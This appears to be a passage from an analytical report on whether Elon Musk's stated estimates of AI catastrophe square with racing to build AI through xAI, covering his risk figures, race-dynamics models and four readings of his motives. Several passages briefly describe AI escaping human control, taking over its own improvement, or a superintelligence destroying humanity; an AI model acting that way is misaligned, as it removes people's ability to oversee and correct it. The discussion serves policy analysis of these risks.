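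Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. He also outlined a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit evaluators like Anthropic's. The law would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace frontier development more generally. He still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, but he was now asking for legal limits on how fast his own company could develop AI, which Musk had not done in July or September.

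## Can someone who fears AI consistently race to build it?

Like Musk, Amodei builds the technology he warns about. Whether this is consistent depends on how likely each man thinks a catastrophe is and how he expects his own company to change that likelihood.

### The probabilities Musk has given

Musk gave a number for the danger at least four times between March 2024 and March 2025. At the Abundance Summit, a technology conference, he put the chance that AI would end humanity at 10–20%, according to Windows Central. In October 2024, he gave the same range for the chance that AI "goes bad". He was raising billions for xAI at the time, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) in *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance that AI*. He also told the podcaster Joe Rogan that there was "only 20% chance of annihilation", according to Sportskeeda. In March 2025, he gave Senator Ted Cruz's podcast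 a figure for the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity, which the Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported in *马斯克：值得承担致命AI风险，AI最有可能带来全民富足* (2026).

Musk has been vaguer since. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), Minton Beddoes asked him directly about the 10–20% range, and he replied with a short speech about the eventual cooling of the universe. He again gave no figure in a December interview with the American magazine *Tablet*, reported by 凤凰网.

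| Date | Question or subject | Musk's answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Chance that AI ends humanity | 10–20% | Windows Central |
| October 2024 | Chance that AI "goes bad" | 10–20% | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| February 2025 | Whether AI could be a net benefit, for example by solving engineering problems | 80% for a good outcome, 20% for "annihilation" | Sportskeeda |
| March 2025 | Chance of killer robots wiping out humanity | 10–20% | IT之家 |
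| July 2026 | Whether there was still a 10–20% chance that killer robots would end humanity | "In the long run, we're all dead"; earlier in the interview, "not zero" | The Economist |
| September 2026 | Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within ten years | Roughly agreed with one in ten | Legum |
| 1 December 2026 | What stage of development civilisation has reached | A superintelligence might destroy all or nearly all of humanity; the chance is "not zero" | 凤凰网 |

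Musk's estimate stayed at 10–20% during the period when he gave one, but he did not always apply it to the same event. The chance that AI goes bad should be higher than the chance that it kills everyone, since it could go bad in other ways, yet he gave the same range for both. After telling Rogan that annihilation was 20% likely, he described an all-powerful "woke nanny AI" that executes people for misgendering someone, which would be tyranny rather than extinction. He seems to use 10–20% to mean that the danger is serious but a good outcome is more likely, so his real estimate could have shifted a good deal without changing the range he gave.

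Two later sources make Musk's 10–20% estimate look more recent than it is. In September 2026 Cruz said Musk had told him 10–20%, according to TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026), but Cruz may have been remembering his own podcast. The summary in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a partial transcript of the *Economist* interview, says Musk still believes in a 10–20% risk, but in the transcript itself only the interviewer uses the number.

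IT之家 concluded that Musk's forecasts had become much more optimistic, and he does talk more about abundance than he did in 2014. However, he was already saying in June 2023 that a good outcome was the most likely one. His estimate of the risk may have fallen by July 2026, but it was near 10% again by September, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

### His reasons for taking part

Musk's attitude to stopping AI changed more clearly than his estimate of the risk. In 2023 he wanted it on record that there should be a pause. In July 2026 he said he sometimes thought that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely result of AI was incredible abundance for everyone. He had earlier said at the Abundance Summit that the probable good scenario outweighed the bad one.

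This is a reason not to stop forever, but a poor reason not to pause. Suppose AI has an 85% chance of bringing abundance and a 15% chance of killing everyone. Stopping forever would give up the 85% chance of abundance. A two-year pause that cut the risk to 10% would delay abundance by two years but raise its chance to 90%.

Musk also argued that nobody can stop AI. He told The Economist that he had long declined to take part in AI, and that he created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. Anthropic then split off from OpenAI and became, in his view, the leader. He said these events had unintentionally sped up AI, and that "all roads lead to acceleration". He said he could either be sad about it or "join the club".

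Musk says that founding one laboratory sped up the whole field, so founding another might do the same. This weakens the argument that he gives nothing up by joining the race because his staying out would change nothing. Someone can consistently believe that one person can speed AI up but can't slow it down. That belief gives him a good reason to stay out, unless he expects to improve the outcome in some other way.

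Minton Beddoes asked Musk whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10–20% chance of blowing up. He said yes, but asked her to suppose that nothing could be done about it, and added that people could only try to make the bad outcome less likely. Unlike a rocket passenger, an AI developer who accepts those odds also risks the lives of people who never agreed to them.

Musk is also open about being motivated by curiosity. In June 2023 he said that if there was an AI apocalypse, he would want to be alive to see it, according to Mollman. He said much the same at the launch of Grok 4 two years later (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). Curiosity may explain some of his enthusiasm, but it does not justify building AI, since he could watch without owning an AI company.

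### Getting there first when nobody can stay in control

Musk reportedly gave a bolder reason to the staff of Cursor, the coding company SpaceX bought in August 2026. He said AI models were sure to become too advanced for humanity to control, so SpaceX had to "build the technology before other companies did". The quoted words are a paraphrase from The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*, published on 24 August and based on five unnamed people. Musk spoke around 15 August, according to Gizmodo's *Not ‘Used to Losing’*, which describes that report in detail. No recording of the talk is public.

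The first half of the remark is easy to believe because Musk had said much the same on the record a month earlier. He told The Economist that people were unlikely to still be in charge in ten years, comparing them to chimpanzees trying to govern humans, and that it would be "an exercise in vanity" to think he could control an AI vastly smarter than himself. The second half, that his company must therefore be first, depends on the unnamed sources, though it resembles what he wrote to his OpenAI co-founders about Google.

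He was also trying to motivate new employees, and he gave the Cursor staff a commercial reason to hurry alongside the one about humanity's future. He reportedly told them that Tesla and SpaceX dominated their markets, that xAI had fallen behind and that he wasn't used to losing. In March he had written that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was being rebuilt.

Landymore objected that the argument makes no sense, because if AI will inevitably escape human control, it shouldn't matter who builds it first. He compared Musk's reasoning to believing that everyone will die in a nuclear war and deciding to build the biggest bomb before anyone else. He also pointed out that Musk didn't argue, at least coherently, that only his own company could be trusted to build AI safely.

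The objection is right if nothing a developer does can affect how an uncontrollable system behaves. But developers may still influence a system they later can't control, just as the way parents raise a child still matters once the child is grown. Musk made roughly this point in July, when he said people should try to make sure AI has good values and cares about humanity. He still thought truth-seeking and curiosity mattered most, as he had when he launched xAI.

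So there can be a reason to be first, but only under demanding conditions. The values a developer gives a system would have to last after the system became more capable than its makers, and developers don't yet know how to ensure that. The first system would also have to get far enough ahead to shape what came later. If five companies build one within a few months of each other, coming first may matter very little. And xAI would have to do a better job than whoever would otherwise have won, which is hard to believe given its safety record.

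Musk's premise also makes haste more dangerous. A rushed developer might be able to repair its mistakes if people could correct a superintelligence after building it. If they can't, everything depends on the work done beforehand, and a company should want more time for it. Landymore therefore had good grounds to find inevitability a strange reason to hurry, though he was wrong that it removes every reason to take part.

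### When joining a race reduces the danger

Someone who fears AI could most prefer that every developer pause. If the others refuse, he might still prefer a race that includes a careful developer to one that doesn't. He could then call for a pause while building AI without contradicting himself. This is a better argument for Musk's conduct than one that assumes AI is inevitable.

Some invented numbers show what this argument requires. Suppose there is a 20% chance of catastrophe if any of the existing companies wins the race. Suppose also that Musk's company is more careful, so the chance is 10% if it wins, and that it has a one-in-four chance of winning. The overall risk is then 17.5% (three quarters of 20% plus one quarter of 10%), so his entry has cut it by 2.5 percentage points.

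But a new competitor also gives everyone a reason to test less and release sooner. If this haste adds one percentage point to the 17.5% risk, Musk's entry has still helped. If it adds four, the risk is 21.5% and he should have stayed out. His entry does harm if the haste adds more than 2.5 points, which is a seventh of 17.5%.

The reduction is his chance of winning multiplied by the difference between his rivals' risk and his own. In each row below, his rivals' risk is 20%.

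| His chance of winning | Risk if he wins | Overall risk before added haste | Added haste that would cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 17.5% | 2.5 points |
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 1 point |
| 25% | 20% | 20% | No benefit to cancel |
| 25% | 30% | 22.5% | No benefit; he has already added 2.5 points |

Musk joining the race to build AI reduces the risk only if he is more careful than the companies he would beat. Otherwise, any haste he adds makes things worse, however sincere his fear of AI.

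It also matters which company he beats. Suppose he has two equally strong rivals, one with a 10% risk and one with a 30% risk, so the average is still 20%. If his one-in-four chance of winning comes entirely from the careful rival's share, the overall risk stays at 20%, even though his own risk is only 10%. This could easily happen if a newcomer takes staff and customers from the most cautious laboratory.

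The example assumes that care doesn't slow a developer down, but testing takes time. A developer that cuts its own risk from 20% to 10% may also cut its chance of winning from 25% to 10%. Joining the race would then reduce the overall risk only if the added haste raised it by less than one percentage point. *To Regulate or Not* (Han et al., 2020), a mathematical study of AI races, found that developers who ignore safety tend to win when a company can gain a decisive lead quickly, which suggests a need for regulation. In a slower race, some rules can do more harm than good by discouraging useful risks. Musk expects AI to exceed all human intelligence combined in about five years, so by his own forecast this is a fast race, which a careful company is likely to lose. The Anh Han, the study's lead author, was among the 2018 recipients of grants from Musk's gift.

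An older study, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), models a race in which each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed, and the first to finish wins. Adding teams can increase the danger, as can greater hostility between them, especially if taking risks helps a team win more than skill does. The danger also grows when teams know more about each other's abilities. This counts slightly against Musk's plan for competitors to test each other's AI models, though they would learn about a model only a week or two before its release. Both studies are theoretical, so they can show how a race might become dangerous but not how much risk xAI added.

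The industry's history is a better guide, though a rough one. Musk co-founded OpenAI because he distrusted Google. He told The Economist that Anthropic exists only because its founders didn't trust Altman and left OpenAI. Musk then founded xAI because he distrusted OpenAI. Each time, the founders could have made the calculation above and concluded that the world needed one more careful lab, but by Musk's own account the result was faster AI.

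The numbers for Musk's own company look worse than the invented ones. xAI's failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's safety index is an uncertain guide to how it would handle a superintelligence, but it gives little reason to think xAI would be twice as safe as its rivals. xAI probably isn't the favourite to win either, since Musk called Anthropic's Fable "clearly the smartest model" in July and told the Cursor staff in August that Grok was behind.

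Musk could sincerely have expected in 2023 that xAI would be safer than its competitors, and a plan can be consistent even if it relies on a mistaken estimate. But once that estimate proves wrong, the argument for starting the company becomes an argument for making xAI more careful than its competitors or dropping out of the race. It is hard to use that argument to defend spending billions on AI every quarter while the company's own safety work lags behind.

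Running xAI may also let Musk influence the race even if the company doesn't win it. It got him a place among the signatories of the Joint Commitment and gives him a model to offer for peer review. This benefit counts for less because he already had influence. He had addressed the nation's governors and helped publicise the pause letter before xAI had a product.

### Four readings of his record

That calculation includes only catastrophes. Someone who also thinks Google or OpenAI controlling AI would be a disaster has another reason to compete, even if their own company is no safer. Whether Musk is consistent therefore depends partly on his motives, which people have interpreted in four main ways.

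| Reading | Policy position to expect | Conduct to expect |
|---|---|---|
| His beliefs changed | Weaker demands for rules as his fear fades | Faster building and less concern for safety |
| He prefers rules for everyone and races without them | Steady support for binding rules, including ones that cost xAI money | Racing, but with cheap precautions taken early and willing compliance with safety laws |
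| He backs whatever helps his companies | Support for a slowdown when xAI is behind, and opposition when it leads | Lawsuits against costly rules, and friendlier words for customers than for competitors |
| He objects to other people's control more than to speed | Support for measures that weaken a dominant company, and resistance to anyone who could overrule him | Tight control of his own companies, and help for a leader's rivals even if it speeds AI up |

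IT之家 comes closest to arguing that his beliefs changed. Minton Beddoes reminded him of the 2023 letter and asked whether he had changed his view, since he now seemed very relaxed. He answered that there was still risk but that he had decided to look on the bright side. That describes a change of mood. People can stop dwelling on a danger without thinking it is any smaller, and the figures in the table give little sign that he thinks this one is. His mood also varies, and he said his feelings about AI could go from exhilaration to terror within a day. At the All-In Summit in September he called the danger very significant, and also joked that we are all going to die anyway, according to TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt* (2026).

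Musk is the main source for the view that he wants rules for everyone and races only because there are none. He told the governors in 2017 that companies had to race unless a regulator stopped them all, and said in 2026 that he couldn't stop AI even if he wanted to. His support for SB 1047 fits this view, because the law would have applied to xAI. But if he races only because there are no rules, he should have taken the easy precautions anyway, and xAI published its safety framework late. He should also have objected when the House voted to stop states enforcing AI laws. And he later proposed voluntary testing by competitors, which is much weaker than the regulator he wanted in 2017, even though he thought the danger was more immediate than ever.

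OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's principles followed his business interests. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* said more mildly that his choice to be optimistic "conveniently serves his own interests", and Landymore called his worldview self-serving. His treatment of Anthropic is good evidence for them. Early in 2026 he was attacking the company and one of its researchers, Amanda Askell. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026) called this a "megatilt", a gambler's term for losing one's temper and judgement. In May Anthropic became a large customer of SpaceX, and by July Musk was saying that nobody he had met there had set off his "evil detector". He may have changed his mind after getting to know them, but the timing also fits the explanation that he was serving his own interests.

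This reading does not easily explain his early warnings or his position on SB 1047. Nor does it easily explain why he opposes banning American companies from using Chinese models, since a ban would spare Grok some cheap competition. Tesla's factory in Shanghai may give him a reason to stay friendly with China, but Musk owns so much that almost any position he takes will help one of his companies. The reading is therefore worth much only when it predicts his position in advance.

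One view is that Musk mainly minds other people being in control of AI. Sutskever and Brockman gave the earliest version in 2017, when they told him that his plan could make him a dictator. After the Cursor meeting, Gizmodo similarly wrote that he apparently trusts only himself to control AI. This reading explains why he could found two laboratories to compete with companies he distrusted, and why he now rents chips to OpenAI's strongest rival. It also fits his remark to Rogan about a "woke nanny AI", where the system's values frightened him. When Minton Beddoes asked whether one person should have so much control over SpaceX, he said he needed it to pursue projects that take five to ten years, such as a base on Mars, without investors punishing him for a bad quarter.

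Musk told The Economist there was a good chance that Chinese companies would lead in AI at some point, and the magazine found him much less worried about this than Amodei. Someone who cared above all about who controls AI should be alarmed by that prospect. Musk also said that controlling companies won't really matter once AI is in charge. So if he wants control, either he wants it for the years before then or he hasn't thought through what his own forecast implies.

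More than one of these readings can be true. Musk could fear AI, prefer a general slowdown, trust himself more than his rivals, and also be a little too quick to equate his companies' interests with humanity's. Most of his decisions don't show which motives drove him, because he was usually trying to catch up and a slowdown would have helped him whether or not he was sincere. Grok 4's brief lead in July 2025 was an exception, and his statement at its launch that he wanted to be there even if AI turned out badly was not a call for restraint. The clearest test would be a binding law that delayed Grok while it was ahead, which he should support if he mainly wants rules for everyone and oppose if he mainly wants xAI to win.
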